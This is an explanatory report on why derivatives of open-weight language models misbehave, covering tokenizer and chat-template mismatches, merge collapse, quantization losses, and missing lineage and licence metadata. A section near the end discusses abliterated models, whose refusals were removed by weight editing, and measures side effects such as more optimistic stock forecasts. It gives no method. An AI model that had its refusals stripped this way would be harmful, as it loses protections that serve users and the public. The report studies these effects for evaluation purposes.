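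martinsu then ran a script on 6,014 language models to see how common such mismatches are. By this count, models with mismatched tokenizers receive roughly 10% of downloads. In 968 models with over 500 downloads each, both versions were present and gave different results. In some of the worst cases, a chat marker that should be one token became three.

These figures are weak evidence of how many models work worse. Two tokenizers may differ only on rare characters, and a model is unaffected if its developers trained it with the version that users get by default. martinsu points out both limits and does not present the scan as rigorous research. The scan also did not measure changes in answer quality.

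Version 5 of Transformers, which Hugging Face described in December 2025, has a single file per tokenizer and prefers the Rust version. This should prevent new mismatches within the library, but it does not settle which tokenizer version is right for an older model, and other programs still have their own tokenizers.

Even one tokenizer can split the same text in two ways. Axolotl, a program for fine-tuning, converts each piece of a conversation to token IDs separately and then joins the IDs. Hugging Face's templates join the text before converting it. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* shows that the opening square bracket of an instruction marker becomes token 518 by the first method and 29961 by the second, although the text looks the same on screen. A derivative trained with Axolotl could therefore receive slightly different token IDs in use than it did in training.

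The size of a change in tokenization does not reliably predict how much damage it does. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) examined cases in which a small change altered a model's performance a lot, and others in which a large change had little effect. One possible reason is that some tokens were so rare in training that the model never learned to use them well. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do better on texts in which every ordinary word is a single token. A tokenizer that splits words into more pieces than the original may therefore lower answer quality even if it loses no text.

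Conversion to GGUF adds another risk. llama.cpp, the program that many local applications rely on, has its own code for splitting text into chunks, and a GGUF file contains only the name of the rule to use. The conversion script identifies the rule by running the tokenizer and looking up a fingerprint of the output in a list. In the 2026 thread *The BPE pre-tokenizer was not recognized!*, a user could not convert their fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B because the fingerprint was not on the list and the script does not choose a rule without a match.

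Someone in the thread warned against assigning the unknown fingerprint to a known rule. If the rule were wrong, the conversion would still succeed, and the model would then split text incorrectly without any error. The user assigned it to the Qwen2 rule anyway and reported the problem as fixed. That may well have been the right choice, but to confirm it, the user would have had to compare token IDs before and after conversion on varied text.

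Errors can also occur when a tokenizer turns numbers back into text. A 2026 correction to Transformers, visible on the code-comparison site SemanticDiff, concerns a setting in the conversion of Llama 3's tokenizer that deleted spaces before punctuation. Developers had introduced the rule for a much older type of model. The deletion would rarely matter in ordinary prose, but if the model generated the command "ls .", which lists the files in the current folder, the user would see "ls.", which is not a valid command.

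### Tool use and the repairs of Qwen's templates

Many of the faults that users reported in 2026 concern the tools, such as web search or a command line, that an application can offer a model. The template writes descriptions of the tools into the prompt, and the model responds with a request in a fixed format that the application's parser has to recognize. After the tool has run, the template writes the result into the next prompt. Ordinary chats and most benchmarks never use this part of a template.

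vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives a measured example. In a benchmark with over 1,200 potential tool calls by Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, vLLM could parse only 218, fewer than one in five. The author traced the failures to three incompatibilities between the model's template and vLLM. One of them involved the missing marker for the start of the model's turn, the same marker that Phi-4's template had added too often.

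Alibaba's Qwen models have needed the most repairs. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026) reports a fault in tool calling that affected every redistributor's files because they had all copied the same template. Unsloth corrected it in its own files. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum reported in *Qwen3.5 Tool Calling finally fixed (possibly)* that short tasks then worked, but tool calls in long ones still failed without an error.

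Hobbyists wrote further repairs, the best documented of which is by the Hugging Face user froggeric. *Fixed jinja chat templates for Qwen 3.5 & 3.6 (v20)* (sanjxz, 2026) is a copy that includes its history. froggeric published versions 11 to 19 within nine days in May 2026 and version 20 on 5 June. Some versions undid earlier changes. Version 13 switched tool calls to a common data format to stop crashes in other software, but version 16 returned to the format Alibaba had used in training. Version 11 removed the model's earlier reasoning from the prompt by default, and version 19 kept it.

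In the notes on version 19, froggeric also attributes a new fault to earlier repairs, which had left empty reasoning blocks in the conversation history. The model apparently imitated these blocks. According to the notes, this caused over 80% of the cases in which the model ended its turn too early, but they include no explanation of how froggeric arrived at that number.

Users reported other problems. In *v16*, one user said that the model kept showing its reasoning after they had switched reasoning off, which did not happen with the built-in template. In May 2026, another user, theliphant, reported that after an update the model began stopping at random and printing its tool requests as text. Neither user established the cause, and theliphant suspected that a different program might be at fault.

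Different software can also run the same template differently. The original Jinja interpreter is written in Python, but llama.cpp and several local applications use a smaller one written in C++. sanjxz lists Jinja functions that work in the Python interpreter but crash in the C++ one. froggeric's template lets users type a control phrase to switch reasoning on or off, then deletes the phrase from the message. When the phrase came at the beginning, a silent bug in the C++ interpreter deleted the user's entire message, so the model generated a response without it.

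Two copies of a Qwen model with identical weights may now have different chat templates on purpose. Unsloth changes the template in its Qwen3.6 uploads to support a type of message that some coding tools send. A later edition of *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* extends the repairs to Qwen 3.8 and lists a crash in the official template that occurs when reasoning is off.

The correct behaviour is not always clear. Gemma 4's official template, for example, puts the model's earlier reasoning back into each new prompt during a series of tool calls. An automated report on Hugging Face, *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use*, treats this as a fault. In tests on one derivative, the model got stuck repeating itself in 4 of 12 runs with the official template and in none of 12 with a modified one. If the template made no difference, all four failures would occur under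 the same template about 9% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. The report also claims that the change does not affect scores on single questions, but it gives scores only for the modified template.

In *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a vLLM user reported as a bug that the template vLLM recommends for Gemma 4 left out the reasoning during tool calls. Unsloth's *Gemma 4* guide advises against passing old reasoning into later turns, but a series of tool calls within one turn is a different situation. The best evidence on whether the template should keep reasoning between tool calls would be the format Google used in training, or a larger test of the official model with and without that reasoning.

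Moonshot AI has since stopped using Jinja templates. Its newer model, Kimi K3, uses a Python program that builds the list of token numbers directly, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). This avoids the differences between Jinja interpreters, but serving software now has to run that program or reproduce it exactly. vLLM wrote its own version in both Python and Rust.

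## Weights damaged by merging, compression or editing

A model can have the right tokenizer, template and settings and still answer badly because its weights are damaged. Merging, quantization and direct editing all change weights by calculation, without any training that would correct mistakes. The worst outcome is a collapse, in which the model loses most of its abilities and may write nonsense. Capability loss is milder, because the model still works but makes more mistakes at some tasks, such as arithmetic. A model can also keep its abilities but change its disposition, so that it tends towards different choices where no answer is clearly right, for example by making more optimistic forecasts.

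### Why averaging works for fine-tunes of one base

Let θ₀ be the weights of a base model, and θ₁ and θ₂ the weights of two fine-tunes of it. The difference τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀, known as a task vector, contains everything that the first fine-tuning changed. If the two weights in a weighted average add up to 1, then

λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

An equal average of two fine-tunes of the same base model keeps the base weights at full strength and applies each fine-tune's changes at half strength. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so each part of the network still does the same job in both models, and half of a change often keeps some of the skill. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) cites earlier work in which averaging models that shared part of their training caused almost no loss in performance.

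Two models trained separately have no common θ₀, and their weights may not correspond at all. The table shows two tiny networks, A and B, each with one input and the same two hidden units, but in opposite order. Each unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and then multiplies by an outgoing weight. The network adds the two units' outputs.

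| Network | Unit 1 (in, out) | Unit 2 (in, out) | Output for 2 | Output for −2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 3 | −1, 1 | 6 | 2 |
| B | −1, 1 | 1, 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0 | 0 |

Two models can give the same answer to every input, yet averaging their weights can produce a model that always outputs zero. This can happen when the models have the same hidden units in different orders. A layer with n hidden units has n! equivalent orders, and nothing makes two separate training runs arrive at the same one.

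Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, proposed reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging. For some small image classifiers, the error then did not rise anywhere on the straight line between the two sets of weights. But *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports a much bigger drop in performance from the same technique than Ainsworth and colleagues found. A simpler precaution when merging language models is to use only fine-tunes of the same base model. Software can't enforce this, because it will average any two models of the same shape without raising an error. The mismatched Llama 3 adapter that spoiled a Llama 3.1 merge also loaded normally.

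Merging can also damage a model when the vocabularies don't match. A language model has a table with one row of weights for each token. If two models number their tokens differently, row 5,000 might stand for "river" in one and a closing bracket in the other, and the average of the two rows represents neither token. Simple averaging stops with an error if the tables differ in size, but it merges tables of equal size without warning.

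Even fine-tunes of one base can clash in this way. If one maker uses the first free row for a marker that opens a tool request, and another uses it for a marker that opens hidden reasoning, the merged model has a single row that blends the two markers. MergeKit, a popular merging program, can match rows by the token's text instead of its position, but only if the person merging chooses that option.

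### Collapse among models with the same base

Models that share a base can still fail when merged. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 merges of two to eight models from four families. It classed a merge as destructive if its average score on six benchmarks fell more than 10 percentage points below the base model's, or if its perplexity exceeded 100. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. Seven merges were destructive, while the other 15 stayed within one percentage point of the base model or improved on it.

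Six of the seven destructive merges combined public models, all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and five of those six included a Qwen coding model. Lee and colleagues closely examined one of these, a merge of the 7-billion-parameter maths and coding models. The two models solved 84.4% and 81.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but their merge solved 22.0%. The merge averaged 49.5 on the six benchmarks, compared with 68.0 for the base model.

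That merge applied only half of the averaged change. When Lee and colleagues applied all of it, the average fell to 28.8, roughly what a model would score by guessing on the five multiple-choice tests and getting all the maths wrong. Even the half-strength merge solved none of the problems in the EvalPlus coding test, while the base model solved 62.8% of EvalPlus's basic HumanEval set. The same merge scored 13.4% on HumanEval in a different test program, so the exact zero depends partly on the wording of the prompts, but both scores are too low for the merge to be usable for programming.

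The likely reason is the amount of training. Developers often make coding and maths models by continuing the base model's training on a large body of specialist text, which moves the weights much further than a typical hobbyist fine-tune. Lee and colleagues tested this by training two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging the copies did no harm. They then continued for up to another billion tokens with a learning rate five times as high, so that each training step changed the weights more. Both copies improved on their own material, with perplexity on Japanese text falling from 16.7 to 12.2, but the merged model now scored 35.8, 20.3 points below the base.

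Lee and colleagues also propose a score that predicts collapse before anyone builds the merge:

score = c·√(I / K)

Here K is the number of models, c is the strength at which the merge applies the averaged change, and I is the variance of the task vectors across the models, averaged over the weights. The score is high when the models have moved far from the base in different directions. Five of the seven destructive merges exceeded a threshold of 0.0019, and none of the harmless ones did. Lee and colleagues recorded predictions for 14 merges before testing them, and 12 were right. The other two merges collapsed despite low scores, so a low score does not prove that a merge is safe. The calculation takes only minutes, but it requires the weights of every model used in the merge, and someone who downloads a finished merge may not know which models those were.

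Their repair method, PRISM, kept the five high-scoring merges within about half a point of the base by discarding nearly all of the merge. For the maths and coding pair, PRISM's change to the base was 2.2% as large as the plain average's. Lee and colleagues found that shrinking the plain average to that size worked as well on the six benchmarks (68.1, against 67.8 for PRISM). PRISM was better at coding, with 65.9% on HumanEval compared with 62.2%. However, it lost much of what the maths model had learned, solving only 30.2% of a harder set of maths problems, compared with 53.6% for the maths model alone.

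### Different standards for a failed merge

*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports failure far more often, because it compares each merged model with the specialist models that went into it instead of with the base model. The researchers drew 25 random groups of eight from 64 Mistral-7B adapters, trained for a wide range of tasks, and merged each group. In about two thirds of the groups, the merged model lost more than 30% of the specialist's performance on the worst-affected task. Only one group kept that loss within 10%. A merged model can fail this test and still be better than the base model, so the result doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' finding of 15 harmless merges.

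The losses can be very uneven. Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B separately for eight language tasks and averaged the eight resulting models. Accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell only from 97.1% to 95.1%, but accuracy on WNLI, a test of understanding what pronouns refer to, fell from 84.5% to 12.7%. WNLI questions have two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. The merged model must have given the wrong answer more often than the right one, or often given something that did not count as an answer.

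Cao and colleagues found that the combination of tasks mattered more than the merging method, although DARE did especially badly. This method drops random parts of each task vector and enlarges the rest, and it reduced two of the eight tasks to 0% on Qwen2.5-7B.

Their explanation is that different tasks require different internal states for the same input, and one merged model can produce only one state. If the required states have d dimensions and the two furthest apart are a distance Δ from each other, they put the smallest achievable squared error at

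Δ²·d / (2(d + 1))

With one dimension this is Δ²/4: the best compromise lies halfway between the two states, so it misses each by Δ/2. (In more dimensions the formula describes the worst arrangement, in which the states are all equally far apart.)

The size of the changes to models' weights seems to matter more in predicting a failed merge than how often those changes conflict in direction. This may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether weights can predict a failure. Cao and colleagues found hardly any correlation between merging losses and four measures of conflict between task vectors, such as how often two models' weights changed in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues found that their own measure of conflict worked well. If every change were ten times as large, their score would be ten times as high, while the four earlier measures would stay the same because they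 are all ratios or angles. Lee and colleagues also found that conflict in direction alone was a poor predictor, as Cao and colleagues had.

Most merges of ordinary public fine-tunes appear to do little harm or good. Hitit and colleagues collected 12 public fine-tunes for each of four base models, merged random subsets of them with six methods, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. The simplest method, which adds the task vectors to the base, scored about 1 point above the base on average when it combined all 12. Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their base model, and on average they scored 1.1 points below it. Some fine-tunes may be good at tasks that the benchmarks don't cover.

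Averages can hide collapses here too. One of the more elaborate methods, applied to groups of four fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B, beat the base model in about 10 of 15 merges but scored 8.6 points below it on average. The other five merges must therefore have lost an average of more than 25 points, which fits the all-or-nothing pattern that Lee and colleagues saw.

Benchmarks of the parent models' original skills can also make a merge look more useful than it is. People often merge models to combine their skills, but according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), many of the reported gains shrink or disappear when a test requires the merged model to combine skills from different parents.

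### Models made by stacking layers

Some hobbyists stack the layers of two models to make a larger one, often called a frankenmerge, instead of averaging the models. Each layer is trained on the output of the layer before it, but at the join, a layer trained on the early stages of one network receives the final output of another. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), which describes an automated search for good combinations of layers, warns that a poorly stacked model can produce complete nonsense. The search also had to rescale the values passed between layers. Without rescaling, one stacked model did worse than one of its source models.

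Further training can reduce the mismatch where stacked layers meet, but *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) notes that stacking requires training the entire enlarged model, which cancels much of the saving. Hobbyists can rarely afford that, so they train an adapter instead. In *Qwopus GLM 18B Merged GGUF*, the Hugging Face account botp republishes one maker's description of such an attempt. The maker stacked all 32 layers of one fine-tune of Qwen3.5-9B on all 32 layers of another, and the merged model sometimes produced garbled code with missing brackets. About 14 hours of adapter training on one graphics card mostly fixed this, and the model then wrote long, working web pages.

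On the maker's 44 tests, the raw stack passed 39 and the repaired one 40. One of the two 9-billion-parameter parents passed 41. A difference of one or two tests means little, and the maker warns that the evaluation was not comprehensive. But the stacked file is 9.2 gigabytes, compared with 5.3 for the parent, and it generates text about half as fast, so these tests give no reason to prefer it. The maker also describes the repair training at length but states in two other places that they did no additional training.

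### How rounding erases small weights

Quantization damages weights in a more predictable way. In the simplest 4-bit format in llama.cpp, the 32 weights in a block share one scale s, and the program restores each weight as s·q, where q is a whole number from −8 to 7. As a simplified example, suppose a block has only eight weights and its scale is the largest weight divided by 7. If the largest weight is 2.10, the scale is 0.30.

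| Original weight | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 2.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored number q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Restored weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.10 |

Because of one large weight, the other seven have all become zero. If the last weight had been 0.05, the scale would have been 0.01, and the stored numbers 2, −5, 4, −3, 7, −1, 3 and 5 would have restored every weight exactly. In general, this scheme rounds a weight to zero if its magnitude is less than a fourteenth of the largest magnitude in its block.

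Newer formats limit the damage by giving smaller groups of weights their own scales or by storing sensitive parts of the network with more bits. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives a standard approximation for the remaining error. If neighbouring values on the quantization grid are Δ apart, the error has a variance of about Δ²/12. Removing one bit roughly doubles Δ, which roughly quadruples the variance.

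### Measured losses at each bit width

Kurt converted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 13 GGUF formats with the same software and tested each one. The table shows some of the results. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, MMLU tests its general knowledge, and HellaSwag tests whether it can choose the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Format | Reduction in file size | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
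| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 16-bit | – | 77.6 | 78.9 | 63.5 | 72.5 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0, 8-bit | 47% | 77.5 | 78.8 | 63.4 | 72.5 | 7.33 |
| Q5_0, 5-bit | 65% | 79.1 | 80.1 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 7.43 |
| Q4_K_M, 4-bit | 69% | 77.4 | 79.1 | 62.4 | 72.4 | 7.56 |
| Q3_K_L, 3-bit | 73% | 74.1 | 79.1 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 7.81 |
| Q3_K_S, 3-bit | 77% | 68.3 | 73.9 | 59.3 | 71.9 | 8.96 |

Down to 4 bits, the differences in score are mostly too small to distinguish from chance. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so a score near 78% has a standard error of about 1 point. The 5-bit version almost certainly isn't better at maths than the original. At 3 bits, the format matters a lot. The smallest 3-bit file lost 9.3 points on GSM8K, while the largest lost only 3.6. HellaSwag scores barely changed across these versions.

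A model can collapse when quantized below 3 bits. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports a perplexity of 11.0 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at 16 bits. Quantizing it with GPTQ, a widely used method, raised perplexity to 12.0 at about 4 bits, 15.2 at about 3 and 357.7 at about 2. Another method, HPTQ, reached 22.6 at the same average number of bits as the last of these, so bit count alone does not determine whether a model still works. The seven non-functional Ollama files that Patodiya found are also failures of particular recipes on particular models.

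*Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, in The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running AI on a small budget, reports that some models tolerate compression much better than others, and gives Llama 3.1 8B as an example of one that gets noticeably worse at 4 bits. Kurt's figures for the same model don't really support this, since the better 4-bit formats stayed within half a point of the original on average. The disagreement may come from different 4-bit formats or harder tests. Kurt's benchmarks need only short answers, whereas a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. Another Kaitchup post describes a test of how quantization errors build up when models generate up to 32,000 tokens, and predicts more damage in longer texts.

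### Faulty conversions and their replacements

A quantized file can also be worse than its bit width suggests because something went wrong in making or running it. On 12 April 2026, the redistributor QuantPasture (2026) announced in *MiniMax M2.7 GGUF* that a 4-bit version of MiniMax M2.7, a large Chinese model, was faulty and would be removed. When QuantPasture measured the file's perplexity, the program returned "nan", short for "not a number", which is the result computers give for an impossible calculation. Any calculation that uses a nan value also produces nan, so one can ruin all the output that follows.

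Unsloth traced the problem to a single tensor, one of the tables of weights that make up a model. On 15 April, QuantPasture uploaded a working version that stored this tensor with 6 bits per weight instead of 4. The fault affected 5 of 23 files of this model from one popular redistributor and 10 of 26 from others. The cause was apparently a number that grew too large for llama.cpp to handle. The failures did not follow the usual order of quality, since some files with 4 and 5 bits per weight failed while several smaller ones worked. The error appeared only partway through the test text, so a redistributor who tried a short conversation could have missed it.

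In other files, the fault is less obvious. In February 2026, Unsloth replaced its compressed versions of Qwen3.5 within days of uploading them. Users had noticed that one of its 4-bit files was much worse than comparable files from other redistributors. Unsloth then ran more than 150 comparisons, covering 9 terabytes of files, to measure how far each compressed model's token probabilities differed from the original's. The Kaitchup reports that Unsloth removed a 4-bit number format called MXFP4 from the files for three of the models, which suggests that this format was at least part of the problem. Both Unsloth and bartowski changed files after The Kaitchup tested them, so a published test may describe a version that is no longer online.

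Sometimes a redistributor uploads the wrong file. In a Hugging Face discussion, a user reports that two files labeled as different formats had identical contents. The user had wanted a standard 8-bit file but got one that crashed on an Apple computer, which did not support an operation the file needed. On other hardware the file might have run, and the user might never have noticed the wrong label. The model was not a language model, but the same mistake could happen with one.

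An export can also leave out tensors. A conversion script copies tensors by name, so it may skip any whose names it doesn't recognize. Some programs, including llama.cpp, won't load a language model if a required tensor is missing. Hugging Face's Transformers library usually fills the gap with random numbers and displays a warning, which is easy to miss among many others. If the missing tensors belong to an optional component, such as the one that processes images, the model can work normally with text and fail only when someone gives it an image. There seems to be no published count of such losses.

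### Side effects of removing refusals

Direct editing is meant to change one behaviour, but changing a weight affects everything the model uses it for. Fafuła's study measured these side effects in two abliterated models from huihui-ai, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, using a task unrelated to refusals.

Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read reports and a debate about a company, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the following weeks. It also gave its confidence from 0 to 1 and a one-sentence argument against its own decision. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each decision, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four models. The two official models never refused, so any difference between an official model and its abliterated copy was a side effect of abliteration rather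 than an opinion that refusals had suppressed.

Fafuła chose share prices because nobody can reliably predict them from week to week. No model can do well through skill, so a consistent difference between two models has to come from their inclinations.

| Abliterated compared with official model | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
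| 95% confidence interval | 8.5 to 16.0 | 5.0 to 9.7 |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

The shift towards optimism is the best-supported result, because Fafuła preregistered the prediction and the shift appeared in both model families. A rising market can't explain it, since the official and edited models were given the same reports and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell (9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen).

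Confidence moved in opposite directions, although Gemma's average changed by less than 0.01. The change is clearer in the share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less, which rose from 16% to 30%. Fafuła chose that cut-off after seeing the data, so this result is exploratory. The registered cut-off of 0.45 showed almost no change because the models rarely stated confidence that low. Fafuła also chose the list of uncertainty words after the run, so the result based on that list is exploratory too.

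The edited models still followed instructions well, and all four always answered in the required format. The abliterated Gemma named a specific event or price that would change its mind less often (85% of the time, down from 95%), while Qwen's scores on these checks did not change. Fafuła concludes that a general loss of ability did not cause the shifts. The checks support this only in part, because they cover format and completeness, not reasoning, and results on a task that nobody can do well can't reveal whether a model has become worse at it. The study also covers only one maker's edits, one task and one language, Polish. Another maker's edit of the same model might have different effects.

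Fafuła's earlier pilot shows how easily the effects of compression can be mistaken for those of editing. The pilot compared an official model with an abliterated one, but different programs had compressed them to 4 bits, and one had undergone other technical repairs. The abliterated model's low-confidence answers had disappeared, which looked like an effect of abliteration. When Fafuła repeated the comparison with uncompressed models, the abliterated Gemma gave more low-confidence answers than the official one. The only effect from the pilot that remained was that the abliterated model used fewer words of uncertainty.

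The pilot models also gave inconsistent answers across five attempts at the same decision in 45% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the uncompressed models. Fafuła attributes most of this inconsistency to 4-bit rounding and a more complicated prompt. Because several things changed at once, the pilot can't show how much of its false result came from the mismatched compression alone.

Both of Fafuła's models are small enough for a well-equipped hobbyist. Removing refusals from the largest open-weight models has uncertain results, and in many cases it makes the model worse at other tasks. Even successful removal does not rule out damage elsewhere.

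### What ordinary benchmarks detect

Running almost any benchmark would reveal a full collapse, but the half-strength maths and coding merge is a partial exception. It failed three quarters of the school maths problems and all of EvalPlus. It still scored 55.7% on MMLU, not far below the maths model's 60.2%, so someone who tested only general knowledge would have thought it slightly weak.

Capability loss is easy to miss with multiple-choice tests because the model only has to rank a few given answers. Writing a solution takes hundreds of correct tokens, and one bad token can spoil the rest. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of trimming the same merge. The cruder one lost 19.2 points on GSM8K and up to 28.6 on HumanEval, but only 1.4 on average across five multiple-choice tests. Kurt's smallest 3-bit file lost 9.3 points on GSM8K and less than 1 on HellaSwag. Perplexity is also an unreliable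 measure of this loss. Three of Kurt's 5-bit files had the same perplexity, 7.43, but their GSM8K scores ranged from 75.7 to 79.1. The Kaitchup warns that a tiny change in perplexity can accompany a large loss on real tasks.

Even with a suitable benchmark, testers need a score for the undamaged model, measured in the same way, for comparison. A maths score of 68% looks respectable for a small model unless the reader knows that the original scored 78%.

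A benchmark that counts correct answers would probably not reveal a change in a model's disposition. Fafuła's edited and official models were equally unable to predict share prices and differed only in which way they tended to guess. Finding such a change requires repeatedly asking both models the same questions, ones without a clear answer, and comparing their choices.

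## Missing and false statements about a model's origin

Users can compare a derivative with its parent only if they know which model the parent is. Hugging Face doesn't require publishers to name the parent or check what they enter, so publishers can omit it, name the wrong model by accident, or knowingly name the wrong one.

A false statement about a model's origin is harder to notice than a missing one, and people who download the model can't tell whether it was a mistake or a lie. Whoever listed a Llama 3 adapter as suitable for Llama 3.1 probably made a mistake, but nothing in the files proves it. Comparing weights can show that a label is wrong, but not whether the publisher knew it was wrong.

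The terms of a parent model's licence often apply to its derivatives too. The Gemma licence that Laufer and colleagues examined requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it prohibits some uses, such as sexual chatbots. People who don't know that a model descends from Gemma won't know to follow these terms. If the label names a different parent with a looser licence, they have no reason to look for Gemma's terms.

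Repairs also depend on knowing a model's parent. For example, after Unsloth found the padding fault in Phi-4, nobody could have warned the makers of affected derivatives that did not name Phi-4 as their parent. The same problem would arise with a security flaw, and users of a model that named the wrong parent might wrongly think a warning did not apply to them.

Researchers also rely on the labels, for instance to choose pairs of models for studies of editing or compression. If the stated parent is wrong, they attribute the differences between two unrelated models to the editing or compression.

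### How much information is missing

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) report in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent and over 60% have no model card. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, a report on a tool for comparing weights, cite this work for the claim that over 60% of models have no documented parentage, but that is the figure for missing model cards. Over 70% name no parent. Some of those models were trained from scratch and have no parent to name, so the share with missing information is lower. The figure for model cards is uncertain, since Horwitz and colleagues also give it as "over 50%" and Laufer and colleagues' count puts it at about a third.

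Estimates of missing licences vary even more, partly because popular models have better documentation.

| Study | Models counted | Share with a licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Hugging Face as a whole, about 1.5 million models | 8% |
| *Towards Imputation* | 317,133 language models, January 2025 | 40.8% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, July 2026 | 73.1% |

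The middle row comes from Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*. They looked for a licence in each repository's tags, metadata, configuration file and model card. They also searched for words such as "lora", "merged" or "4bit" to identify how each publisher had made the model, and succeeded for 47.3% of the models. Each kind of information was missing for more than half of the models.

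A configuration file sometimes records a model's parent when the metadata does not, because software may save the name or location of the model it started from. Ajibode and colleagues found an entry for the parent in the metadata or the configuration file for 93.5% of the models. But many entries pointed to a folder on the publisher's own computer. The entry for one compressed model was "/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x", although the model's repository name included the name of its parent, bloomz-560m. After discarding entries that did not match a model in their collection, they had 150,951 links between a parent and a derivative.

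The text of a model card can also identify a parent that the metadata omits. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, Podstawski (2026) searched the cards of 2,055 derivatives with known parents, excluding their metadata, for names of other models. The correct parent appeared in 54.3% of the cards, and in nearly all of those it was the first model mentioned. The result may not apply to models with an empty parent field, because their publishers probably wrote less about them.

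### Scores for automatically generated component lists

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its training data, together with its licence and related documents. Erfan and colleagues generated one for each of the 97,940 models in their sample, with a tool from the software security organization OWASP. The tool scores each list out of 100:

score = P · Σ wᵢ · (fields present in category i ÷ all fields in category i)

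The weights wᵢ are 30 for the model card's contents, 10 for external links and 20 for each of three other categories. P lowers the score if important fields are missing. The average score was 54.31, and all scores lay between 46.6 and 68.7.

A score of about half overstates how much information publishers provided. Every list got all 20 points for the required fields, such as the list's format and serial number, which the tool can supply itself. The average list got only 19.5% of the points for the contents of the model card. Almost every list contained a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) were more than placeholder text.

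Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. The field for intended use was empty in all 97,940 lists, although many model cards have a section on it. The score also has little to do with lineage, because none of the fields Erfan and colleagues report names the parent model. Many of the 269 models with the highest score were GGUF conversions, so a redistributor can evidently get the top score for a copy, and the score does not measure whether the copy works.

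### How developers trace a model's parents

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 developers who use such models in their software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. The table shows how respondents check which base model they are working with.

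| Method | Publishers | Users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tags and model cards on the hub | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Academic publications | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| The organization's reputation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

Most of these checks depend on what a publisher chose to write. Respondents most often blamed information scattered over several sites (54.0% of publishers and 42.1% of users) and undocumented base models (40.0% of publishers and 45.3% of users). Publishers are partly describing their own habits, since only 22% of them provide complete documentation for more than 80% of their models. Nearly two thirds of publishers reported that time pressure often or always interferes with documentation.

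Publishers and users in the survey said that when they suspect a parent model has a bias or a security flaw, they mostly test their own model's behaviour. Such tests can miss a flaw that appears only under unusual conditions. Few respondents systematically work out which of their models descend from the faulty one, and some users switch to another model.

About 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users invited to the survey took part. People who answer a 20-minute survey about model reuse are probably more careful than average, so the real share who trace lineage may be lower.

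### Licences that change between parent and derivative

Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between a model and its stated parent. In 14.98% of them, or about 48,000, the model and its parent had different licences. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences, such as those for Gemma and Llama, towards permissive ones. They found a single ordering of the 20 most common licences that accounts for 84% of the changes.

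A derivative can carry a different licence from its parent if the parent's licence allows it. Apache 2.0, for example, lets people release their modifications under other terms. But when publishers replaced the Gemma licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes its conditions. They also released some derivatives of models with a non-commercial licence under MIT, which allows anyone to sell copies. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain much of the pattern, since a publisher can choose a familiar licence without reading the parent's.

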